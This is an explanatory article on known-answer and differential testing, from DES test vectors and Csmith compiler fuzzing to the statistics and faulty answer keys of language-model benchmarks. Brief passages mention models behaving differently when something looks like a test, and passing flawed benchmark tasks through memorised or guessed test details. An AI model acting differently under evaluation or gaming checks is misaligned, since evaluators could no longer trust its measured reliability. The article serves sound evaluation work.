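# Known-answer and differential testing of language models

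## What known-answer and differential tests are

Known-answer tests and differential tests are two ways of finding errors in a system's output. Engineers have long used them on encryption devices and compilers, and researchers now use both on language models. A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It produces answers, proofs and computer programs by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation.

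Suppose a tester wants to check whether a language model can multiply. In a known-answer test, the tester chooses a problem, such as 17 × 24, works out the answer (408) in advance, and compares the model's answer with it. In a differential test, the tester gives the same problem to two or more systems and compares their answers. One of the systems may be a reference tool, a program the tester already trusts, such as a calculator. If one system returns 408 and another returns 398, the tester knows, without doing the multiplication, that at least one is wrong. If both return 398, the test does not detect the error.

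In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. It can be an answer key, a program, a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a formal proof) or a person. If a tester compares a model with a calculator, the calculator is the oracle. There is no oracle when the tester compares two language models and trusts neither, so a disagreement only marks a problem that somebody should look into.

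A test suite is the whole set of problems in a test campaign. A tester can arrange it as a difficulty ladder, with levels from easy to hard. For example, the first level might multiply one-digit numbers, the next two-digit numbers (such as 17 × 24), and later levels four-digit and then ten-digit numbers. The lower levels are easy to check by hand. The tester hopes that results there will predict results at higher levels, where checking takes more work or no answer key exists, but it is hard to establish whether they do.

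### Test vectors in cryptography

Known-answer tests work best on ciphers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) checks implementations of standard encryption algorithms with test vectors, which are inputs paired with the outputs that a correct implementation must give. Keller and Smid (1998) set out the tests for the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in *Modes of Operation Validation System (MOVS)*. NIST withdrew the document in 2018 because its ciphers were obsolete, but it remains a clear account of why a few vectors can be enough.

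DES encrypts a 64-bit block under a key with 56 working bits, so there are 2^120 possible pairs of block and key, or roughly 10^36. No laboratory could try them all, so the known-answer tests for encryption in the basic mode use 235 pairs.

Such a small number of tests is enough because of how DES is built. Several of its parts only rearrange or copy bits, which makes them linear, meaning that the output for a combination of inputs is the same combination of the separate outputs. Keller and Smid point out that a tester can validate a linear part completely by trying only a basis, which here is the 64 blocks that contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The same is true in the arithmetic example. Suppose a device multiplies its input by 24, and the tester knows from its wiring that it is linear. If it returns 24 for 1 and 240 for 10, it must return 240 + 7 × 24 = 408 for 17, so nobody needs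 to try 17. The nonlinear parts of DES are eight lookup tables of 64 entries each. Keller and Smid chose 19 pairs of key and data to test these tables, which together use every entry at least once.

This reasoning depends on a published standard that specifies the algorithm down to each table entry, a device that always gives the same output for the same input, and a tester who can work out which inputs exercise which parts. Keller and Smid's document includes a case where some of this was missing. The National Security Agency kept the design of a second cipher, Skipjack, classified, so the NIST tests could confirm that a Skipjack chip gave the right outputs for the listed inputs but could not check its components individually. Testing a language model is closer to testing Skipjack. Nobody has a list of the model's parts with the correct behaviour of each, and a model that answers 24 × 1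 and 24 × 10 correctly may still get 24 × 17 wrong.

The DES vectors and their answers were public, so a manufacturer could in principle build a device that passed them but failed on other inputs. Keller and Smid therefore required a further test on pseudo-random data, which runs the cipher through four million cycles and compares the result after every 10,000. *ACVP Symmetric Block Cipher Algorithm JSON Specification* (Celi, 2019) gives the version for DES's successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In its simplest mode, the test runs 100 rounds of 1,000 encryptions and uses each output as the next input, so an error anywhere in the chain will almost certainly change the value that the tester compares.

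NIST now generates test vectors on request. Under its *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*, a laboratory declares what an implementation can do, such as which message lengths it accepts. A NIST server then sends suitable inputs and checks the outputs, so NIST never receives the implementation. Developers can also download sample AES vectors for informal checks, but NIST warns on its *CAVP Testing* page that these do not replace validation. The protocol is still being developed, and *ACVP Symmetric Block Ciphers* (Celi and Hammett, 2026) gives a version of the specification dated October 2026.

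Even here, an implementation can pass every test and still fail on inputs longer than those tested. *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations* (Mouha and Celi, 2020) describes a bug in CoreCrypto, Apple's validated cryptographic library. Its hash functions, which condense an input of any length into a short fingerprint, went into an infinite loop on inputs of about 4 GiB or more. NIST's tests stopped at 65,535 bits, or about 8 kilobytes, roughly half a million times shorter than the inputs that triggered the bug. Mouha and Celi introduced a new test type for large data. Celi's specification lists a related gap in the AES tests, which don't check that one key is used properly over very large amounts of data because of the size of that data.

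### Disagreement in place of an oracle

A compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, is much harder to test with vectors. William McKeeman, who worked on compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL, calls evaluating the result of a test the "ugliest problem in testing" in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998). A tester can produce millions of random programs, but then has to know what each should print. Predicting the output usually means following the same tedious steps as the computer. Crashes are an exception because they are always wrong, so the tester can recognize them without predicting the output.

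McKeeman got around this problem by feeding each program to several compilers and looking only at the programs on which they differed. Usable compilers differ on very few programs, so even after millions of tests a person has only a small number of cases to examine. Much of the method consists of keeping those cases few and readable. Two compilers can differ and both be right, since the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler writer. Similarly, if one system answers an arithmetic question with "408" and another with "four hundred and eight", a careless comparison reports an error.

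A genuine disagreement may also occur in a program of 500 or 600 lines, which is tedious to read. McKeeman's tools shortened such programs automatically. They deleted a statement or replaced a constant with 1, ran the compilers again, and kept the change if the fault was still there. This could take 10,000 compilations or more and typically left a few lines, short enough for a person to see which compiler was at fault. With multiplication, the tester would search for the smallest product on which the two systems still disagree and work it out by hand. The method therefore still needs a human oracle at the end, but only for a few short cases.

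The method depends on good inputs. McKeeman built his test programs at seven levels of what he called increasing quality.

| Level | Test program | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random characters | One compiler crashed on a line too long for its buffer |
| 2 | Random words, separators and spaces | One compiler crashed on the number 1E1000 |
| 3 | Syntactically correct C | One compiler rejected the valid expression 1==1==1 |
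| 4 | Type-correct C, with every name declared | Some programs ran, and gave the first interesting differences in output |
| 5 | Statically conforming C | Most programs ran, but many stopped early, typically on a division by zero |
| 6 | Dynamically conforming C | Checks during a second run removed programs that broke the standard while running |
| 7 | Model-conforming C, grown from a partly written program | Programs printed enough to compare and looked more like real code |

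For arithmetic, level 1 would be random keystrokes, level 3 would be a well-formed expression that might still divide by zero, and level 7 would be the kind of sum a bookkeeper does at work.

The order seems odd at first because each level is a strict subset of the one before, as the computer scientist John Regehr observes in *Levels of Fuzzing* (fuzzing is testing with random inputs). Every type-correct program is also syntactically correct, and every syntactically correct program is also a string of characters. Moving up a level therefore removes possible tests, and with them some of the bugs that a test could trigger. Random characters could in principle expose nearly every bug in a compiler. In practice, the compiler rejects almost all of them early, and the tester runs out of time before one reaches the optimizer, the part that rewrites code to make it faster. Regehr takes "quality"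 to mean how much compiler code the tests reach within a reasonable budget. He advises dividing the budget among all the levels and giving more to those that yield more bugs.

McKeeman's levels nest, so a level 6 program also exercises the parts of the compiler that read characters and check syntax. Arithmetic problems ranked by difficulty don't nest in this way, so a tester who skips to four-digit products may never see a model get 17 × 24 wrong.

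### Csmith and the case against fixed suites

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, 2011), from the University of Utah, was the largest early demonstration of the method. It presented Csmith, a generator of random C programs. Each program had to have exactly one meaning, because otherwise two compilers could produce different results without either having a bug. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, which leave a program with no defined meaning, and 52 kinds of behaviour for which the compiler may choose among options. Csmith avoided the first group and made sure that its programs' results did not depend on the second, partly by analysing the code as it wrote it and partly by adding checks that ran with the program.

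Every Csmith program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from its variables. Yang and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers, ran each compiled version and compared the checksums. With three or more compilers, they could suspect any whose checksum differed from the majority's. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and translated at least one wrongly without a warning.

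From this they concluded that fixed test suites, the main way of testing compilers, are "an inadequate mechanism for quality control". The evidence is strong for GCC and LLVM, whose own large suites had missed these bugs. Unexecuted code does not fully explain the misses, because adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's suite raised the share of lines run only from 75.13% to 75.58%. Yang and colleagues suspect that such coverage measures are too shallow, and that the bugs come from unusual combinations of features in code the suite does run. They found the most distinct crashes with large programs, averaging about 81 kilobytes, that combine many features.

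However, Csmith was poor at finding departures from the written standard, which commercial suites look for, so the two kinds of suite complement each other. A bug count also differs from a failure rate, which is the probability of a wrong result on a problem drawn from a stated population, and random programs are not a sample of the programs people write. Still, Yang and colleagues could show that some of the bugs mattered in ordinary work, because application developers had independently reported at least eight of them.

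Voting worked well with compilers because their errors were largely independent. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program, and they guess that this is because most compiler bugs are in stages that different teams design differently. If all the compilers had given the same wrong output, the vote would not have detected it. Language models that learn from much the same text could well be less independent, so a tester has to measure how often they agree on wrong answers.

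### What has to hold for a language model

Language models have no settled testing procedure comparable to NIST's for ciphers. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft guide to testing language models, and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Applying the methods used for ciphers and compilers to language models requires four assumptions that language models satisfy less well.

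The tester assumes that the oracle is right. A calculator is a reliable oracle for 17 × 24, but the answer key for a hard problem in mathematics or medicine comes from a person who may have made a mistake. If the key is wrong, a model's correct answer is marked wrong. Free-text answers add another source of error, because the oracle must also accept correct answers that are worded unexpectedly.

The tested problems must also represent the intended use. A cipher's test vectors can represent all its other inputs because the tester knows the cipher's structure. With a language model, the tester has to sample problems, and the results apply only to the population sampled. A model's accuracy on a thousand two-digit products is little evidence of its accuracy on invoices with discounts and tax. In a later report, NIST treats this as a statistical problem and estimates what it calls generalized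 accuracy, meaning accuracy beyond the particular items in the test, for 22 language models on three popular benchmarks.

A third assumption is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A correct AES chip gives the same output for the same input in the laboratory and in a bank. A language model usually draws its next token at random, weighted by the computed probabilities, so it can answer 17 × 24 with 408 on one run and 398 on the next. One correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model will be correct every time. The test problems or their answers may also have been in the model's training text, which testers call contamination. The model can then return 408 for 17 × 24 and fail on 17 × 26. Keller and Smid added pseudo-random data to guard against devices built to pass the tests, and new problems serve the same purpose for language models. New problems help less if a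 model responds differently to anything that looks like a test, because they can look like tests too.

Last, the tester needs a usable way to order tests by difficulty. McKeeman's levels are ordered by construction. For multiplication, the number of digits is an unreliable guide, since most people find 1000 × 1000 easier than 17 × 24. An order that suits people may not suit a language model, so the tester has to check it against the model's errors before drawing conclusions from an error-free run on the lower levels.

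## How much confidence a passed test suite gives

Suppose a language model multiplies 100 pairs of four-digit numbers and gets every product right. Its failure rate on such problems may be zero, or it may be 1% and the tester happened to draw 100 problems that the model got right. The tester can't tell which from one run, but can calculate how high the failure rate would have to be to make a perfect score implausible.

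If the failure rate is p, the model gets one problem right with probability 1 − p, and n independent problems right with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 100 passes is 0.99^100, or 37%, so a clean run (one without failures) would be no surprise. At 5%, the chance is only 0.6%. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate at which a clean run would have less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

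(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Passes, no failures | Exact 95% bound on the failure rate | Rule of three | Chance of a clean run if the failure rate is 0.1% |
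|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 5% |

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate is above 3%, a tester with 100 problems will see no failures, and wrongly report a rate below 3%, less than 5% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson method extends this calculation to any number of failures. With one failure in 100, the bound rises to about 4.7%.

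The last column of the table matters most when failures are rare but serious. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines eight suites that test whether a model will produce harmful output. A model that produces it for one prompt in 1,000 would have a 73.1% chance of passing every prompt in StrongREJECT, a suite of 313. Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to bound the failure rate at 1%. The largest has 2,100, but a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

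### What the bound assumes

The rule of three uses no knowledge of how the model works, whereas the DES tests relied on the cipher's structure. The rule's result extends to untested problems only through random sampling, so the test problems have to be drawn independently from the population of problems the model will face in use.

Suppose the model passes 300 problems with four-digit numbers, but one in ten of the problems users send has ten-digit numbers. The suite bounds the failure rate at 1% for the other nine tenths and gives no bound for the ten-digit problems, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. The same issue arises when testers compare AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions in software. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty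 among the factors that change which agent ranks first and whether a company should deploy it.

The oracle also has to catch every wrong answer. If it accepts half of them, the true failure rate can be twice the bound.

Finally, the rule of three requires that nobody has used the problems to adjust the system. If a developer rewrites the instructions after each failure and reruns the same 300 problems until all pass, the system may still fail often on new problems. The developer needs 300 fresh problems to apply the rule.

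### Near-duplicate problems

Similar problems provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. For example, a suite of 300 problems might consist of 30 word problems, each with ten sets of numbers. If the model's success depends only on the wording, it passes or fails all ten versions of a problem together. The tester then has only 30 independent results, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%. Running 30 problems ten times each has the same drawback.

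Most cases lie somewhere between. Survey statisticians use the formula

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of problems in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In the example, a correlation of 0.1 leaves an effective 158 problems and a bound of 1.9%. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 55 problems and a bound of about 5.5%. The formula was built for the precision of averages, so it is only a rough guide for a clean run. A clean run also gives the tester no way to estimate ρ, since all the results are the same. The tester has to take it from other models, or from an earlier version that failed some of the problems.

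*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) includes a calculation of this kind. Its system uses four language models to translate English descriptions into SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems, and revises each translation until it conforms to the language's rules. All 604 combinations of prompt and model eventually conformed, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate. The paper rightly limits this bound to the mixture of cases it tested. But 604 is four times 151, and if all four models received the same 151 prompts, their results may be correlated. In the worst case, the effective sample size is 151 and the bound is 2%. The bound also covers only failures to conform, and conforming is easier than translating faithfully.

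### Repeated and chained use

A model with a low failure rate can still fail almost every day if people use it enough. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula gives the chance that a chain of n steps fails when every step has to succeed, as in a long calculation where each line uses the one before. The table gives the chance that the whole chain succeeds, (1 − p)^n.

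| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Passing every single-step test is weak evidence that a model can complete a long chain of steps. After 300 passes without a failure, the tester can't rule out a failure rate of 1% per step, and at that rate a chain of 100 steps fails more often than it succeeds. To show with the same confidence that such a chain succeeds at least 95% of the time, the tester has to show that the failure rate is at most about 0.05% per step, which takes about 5,840 passes without a failure.

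Testers can instead run whole chains. By the exact formula, 59 complete chains without a failure give the same 5% bound. This takes 5,900 steps, so the amount of testing is almost the same, but testers no longer have to assume that steps fail independently. That assumption is doubtful for language models. A model may correct a mistake, in which case the table is too pessimistic. But one mistake may also lead to others, or later steps may be harder than any in the suite. Researchers therefore also measure directly how success changes with task length.

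Failures also differ in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. The rule of three counts both kinds equally, so a tester who cares about the catastrophic ones needs a separate bound for them, and usually a much larger suite.

### What a clean ladder shows

If a model passes all 100 multiplication problems at each of five difficulty levels, from two-digit to six-digit numbers, the rule of three bounds its failure rate at about 3% on every level. This bound holds for all five levels at once, because if the failure rate at any level were higher, the model would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 100 problems at that level.

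The tester could instead pool the 500 passes and get a bound of 0.6%. This bound is valid only for the average failure rate over equal numbers of problems from each level. A failure rate of 3% on six-digit products and zero on the other levels also averages 0.6%, so a user who mostly multiplies six-digit numbers should rely on the 3% bound for that level.

The ladder gives no bound on the failure rate for seven-digit products unless the tester assumes something about how the rate changes with difficulty. If the rate doubles from each level to the next, the 500 passes bound it at about 1.5% at level five and about 3% at level six. If it grows tenfold, the bounds are about 2.7% and 27%. Both assumptions fit the run equally well, because a run without failures contains no information about how fast failures increase. The rate could also jump, as it did with the CoreCrypto bug, which no smooth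 trend from short inputs would have predicted.

A ladder is therefore more useful for prediction if the model fails some of its problems. If the model fails 1, 3 and 9 problems in 100 on three successive levels, the tester can extrapolate from the trend, though so few failures make it uncertain.

### Bayesian estimates

To calculate the probability that the failure rate is below 3%, the tester has to use Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The rule of three uses no prior, so its 95% confidence level is not that probability.

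The simplest prior treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n passes and no failures, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)). For 100 passes this is 2.92%, almost exactly the earlier bound. Under the same prior, the chance that the next m uses all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so after 100 passes the chance of another 100 without a failure is about 50%.

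Other priors give very different answers. A tester might start with a 50% probability that the system never fails on these problems and spread the other 50% evenly over all failure rates. After 100 passes, the probability that it never fails is 99%, and the chance of another 100 passes is 99.5%. This prior is reasonable for a calculator, because a correct circuit gives correct products every time. It is hard to defend for a language model that draws its tokens at random, so 100 correct products should reassure a tester much more about a calculator than about a language model.

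Bayesian methods can also combine results from several groups of problems. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn et al., 2025) applies methods of this sort to a benchmark made up of many visual tasks. In a hierarchical model, the groups' failure rates are draws from a common distribution, so the results for one group also inform the estimates for the others. On the arithmetic ladder, clean runs on four levels would lower the estimated failure rate for the fifth. This helps if the levels are alike, but the estimate will be too low if the fifth is much harder, so the statistical model needs a term for difficulty.

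### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of problems a model gets right, usually measured with one attempt per problem. Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose both score 90%. Model A always gets the same 90% of the problems right and the rest wrong, while model B has a 90% chance of getting each problem right on every attempt. If a tester asks each question ten times, model A answers correctly all ten times on 90% of the questions, but model B does so on only 35% (0.9^10). Model A's failures are easier to manage because the tester can find them and avoid using the model on similar problems.

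In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) measure this with a consistency score. They run each task several times, call the share of successes p̂, and average (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the result is always the same and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Model A would score 1 and model B about 0.64. A task the agent always fails also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

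The difference appears in real benchmarks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* compares two tasks on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. One task is to answer questions about small tables of data, and the other is to judge whether an argument is logically valid. On the table task, the models' results varied less between runs of the same question and more between questions. That makes the table task closer to model A and the logic task closer to model B.

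*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that every model it tested sometimes failed safety tests when given the same prompts repeatedly with the same settings. Estimates of the failure rate started near zero and settled only after a moderate number of repeats. The paper concludes that testing each prompt once underestimates the risk. This is usually true for an individual prompt, since one that fails once in 50 runs will probably pass a single test. Over a large random sample of prompts, however, one run of each still gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, although it can't identify which prompts fail occasionally.

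Users rarely repeat a prompt word for word. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested what happens when the request changes slightly. They started from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words. For each prompt they used a language model to produce nine variants:

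- three that reworded the request
- three that added a further, compatible requirement
- three that changed a detail, such as the number of words, or set the same requirement in a different task

The study's measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 groups in which a model satisfies the requirements of all ten prompts. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 95.9% on the original prompts and a reliable@10 of 78.4%, the best of the 46 models tested. On word-count requirements, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0%, while Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. The ranking also changed, with Gemma-3-IT-27B placing 17th among the open models by accuracy and seventh by reliable@10.

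These drops look large partly because passing all ten prompts in a group is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten in only 66% of the groups. It actually did so in 78.4%, which means that its failures cluster in certain groups. On word counts, Qwen3-32B would pass all ten in about 16% of the groups if its results were independent, but it did so in 40.0%. A tester who counted all 5,410 prompts as independent tests would therefore overstate the evidence, as with the 30 word problems above.

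Changing the prompt causes more failures than chance alone. Dong and colleagues also ran the original prompts ten times each with random sampling. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model with an accuracy of 87.6%, passed all ten runs on 71.0% of the prompts, but its reliable@10 was 58.8%. Part of that gap reflects harder tasks, since two of the three kinds of variant change what the model has to do. GPT-5 passed the original and three variants in 90.4% of the groups when the variants only reworded the prompt, and in 86.5% when they added requirements.

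The measure is also sensitive to mistakes in the tests. One faulty prompt is enough to make a model fail the whole group, so if 1% of the prompts were impossible to satisfy, nearly 10% of the groups would be impossible to pass. Dong and colleagues corrected faulty prompts in IFEval and screened the new ones with an automatic checker that caught 898 of 900 planted errors. Faulty prompts are therefore unlikely to explain most of GPT-5's drop, though they may explain some of it.

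### Statistical guidance for evaluators

Official guidance on these questions is recent. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to choose varied problems, so that a quirk shared by many of them has less effect on the result, and to calculate in advance how many problems they need. It also recommends testing under conditions close to actual use and comparing automatic scoring with human judgement on a representative sample. These steps address the assumptions behind the rule of three, but the document does not cover how to interpret results.

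In its work on statistical models, released in February 2026, NIST asks evaluators to state whether they are estimating accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because another sample of questions could have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark while the evidence is too weak to show a difference in generalized accuracy.

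The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy. Evaluators can narrow the interval by running each question several times. NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. These mixed models give even narrower intervals but require more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

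The usual standard error formula doesn't work when a model passes every test. If a model gets 100 out of 100 right, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails. The Clopper-Pearson method instead gives a lower limit of about 97%.

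## Tests with a fixed answer key

The rule of three assumes that each recorded pass or failure is correct. To get that result in a known-answer test, the tester writes the problems, sets the answer key, prompts the model, extracts an answer from its output, and grades the answer. A mistake at any step can make the model look better or worse than it is.

The problem "A shop has 17 boxes of 24 pencils. How many pencils does it have?" has one correct answer, which a model is unlikely to guess. If the test offered four choices per problem, a model that knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 85%, because a quarter of its guesses would be right. Writers of harder tests also try to rule out shortcuts. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred mathematics problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Its developer, the research institute Epoch AI, has reviewers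 check that a model generally can't reach the answer by pattern matching.

The tester should fix the answer key before running any model, since a fluent wrong answer can persuade someone who hasn't yet worked out the right one. A calculator supplies the key for the pencil problem. For a research problem, the key is the author's own solution, which another expert has to check.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the full prompt, which sets the conditions of the test. The model may reason at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. It has a limit of 1,000,000 tokens, and once it has used 660,000, it must submit an answer in its next message. A model that submits nothing scores zero, the same as for a wrong answer. The failure rate therefore applies to the model with these tools and limits, and could differ with others.

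Next, a program has to find the answer in the model's text. If the model writes "17 boxes of 24 make 408 pencils", a program that extracts the first number gets 17 and marks the correct answer, 408, wrong. Epoch AI avoids this by having the model submit a short Python function that returns the answer.

Grading a number is easy, as long as the grader treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. Computer code is harder to grade because many different programs can be correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, grades code. Each problem is a reported issue from an open-source Python project. The model receives the issue's description and the project's code, and writes a fix. The fix must pass two groups of hidden tests: tests that failed until a human programmer solved the issue, and tests that check that the rest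 of the program still works. These tests are the answer key, so a fault in them has the same effect as a wrong number in an arithmetic answer key.

### Wrong keys

Suppose a key gives the wrong answer to 50 of 1,000 problems. A model that makes no mistakes differs from the key on those 50 and scores 95%. A model that gets 1% of the problems wrong differs from the key on about 60 and scores about 94%. A tester who knows that roughly 5% of the key is wrong may attribute all 60 mismatches to errors in the key and miss the ten real failures. Somebody has to check the mismatches one at a time to find them.

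An error in the answer key seldom raises a model's score, because the model would have to make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. If a model scores 99% on this test, the tester should suspect that the model has seen the key.

Developers tend to retire a benchmark once models score 90% to 95%, assuming that errors in the benchmark account for the rest. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) examines fifteen such benchmarks, covering mathematics, logic, tables, reading, common sense and images, using between 109 and 600 questions from each. Vendrow and colleagues ran a differential test with the answer key as one of the systems. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key, except for the image questions, all of which they relabelled.

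The researchers corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One contradictory problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, mentioned ten cattle stalls at first and twenty later. Of the 300 GSM8K questions they used, the researchers removed 26 and corrected the answer to one. Those 27 questions are 9% of the sample, although the paper's text gives the figure as 5%.

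On average, the models made 10.1 errors on the original GSM8K questions and 5.2 on the cleaned ones, so about half of the apparent failures were real. On SVAMP, another set of simple arithmetic problems, 77% of the errors disappeared. Two of the three logic benchmarks needed no changes, because programs had generated both the questions and the answers.

All 24 models and settings in the study still got at least one of the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions wrong. Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 as if there had been a remainder. On new problems of this kind whose answer was a prime number, it made the same mistake 20% of the time. Three other models gave the wrong answer more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events happened second.

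These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the error counts are out of date. Dong and colleagues found that a more recent model, GPT-5, can also be unreliable on simple requests.

The cleaning method misses a wrong key when every model agrees with it, because nobody then looks at the question. The cleaned sets are also small. A run with no errors on 274 questions puts an upper bound of only about 1.1% on the failure rate, and the smallest set has 100 questions. Vendrow and colleagues accept that sets of this size can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 1% of the time.

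### The audits of 2026

Audits of harder benchmarks found more faults. The percentages in the table are hard to compare because the auditors used different methods to choose which problems to review.

| Benchmark | Problems reviewed | Problems with faults | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (sample of 300) | Those on which a model disagreed with the key | 27 | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 138 that one model did not solve consistently | 82 | At least 16% |
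| SWE-bench Pro (731) | 286 that an automatic filter flagged | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath (350) | The whole set, with AI assistance | 147 | 42% |

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems to screen out faulty ones, and kept 500. For its February 2026 audit, it selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because faults are most likely among problems that a strong model fails. Selecting problems this way would also miss those whose tests let wrong fixes pass.

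In 49 of the 82 faulty problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so fixes that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. If no correct fix could pass any of the 82, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

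OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. A separate review, with five engineers on each task, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

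Leading models had by then reached 80.3% on these tasks, up from 23.3% eight months before. If 30% of the tasks rejected correct work, a model could legitimately score no more than about 70%. The scores are higher partly because some of the broken tasks instead have tests that check too little and pass incomplete fixes. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category and the engineers 9.4%. Without these tasks, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark is unfair to correct solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, similarly found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. A ceiling of around 76% is still below 80.3%, so the best models probably passed some of the unfair tasks, either by guessing the tests' requirements or through prior knowledge of them.

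An early estimate of the errors in an answer key can be far too low, as FrontierMath shows. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version in June that fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

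Reviewers who read through a solution can easily accept its author's mistakes. Models that solve the problem from scratch are less likely to repeat them, which may be why the later review found so many more. The method requires models strong enough that their disagreements with an expert are worth checking.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The faulty version was therefore still usable for comparing models, but not for estimating a failure rate. If all 147 faults had led to wrong answers in the key, a perfect model would have scored 58%. On the corrected problems, the best model that month, Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on the three lower tiers and 88% on the hardest.

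### Contamination

Contamination can let a model pass a faulty test. If the hidden tests require a function name that the description omits, a model that remembers the real project can still supply it. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI staff had judged almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

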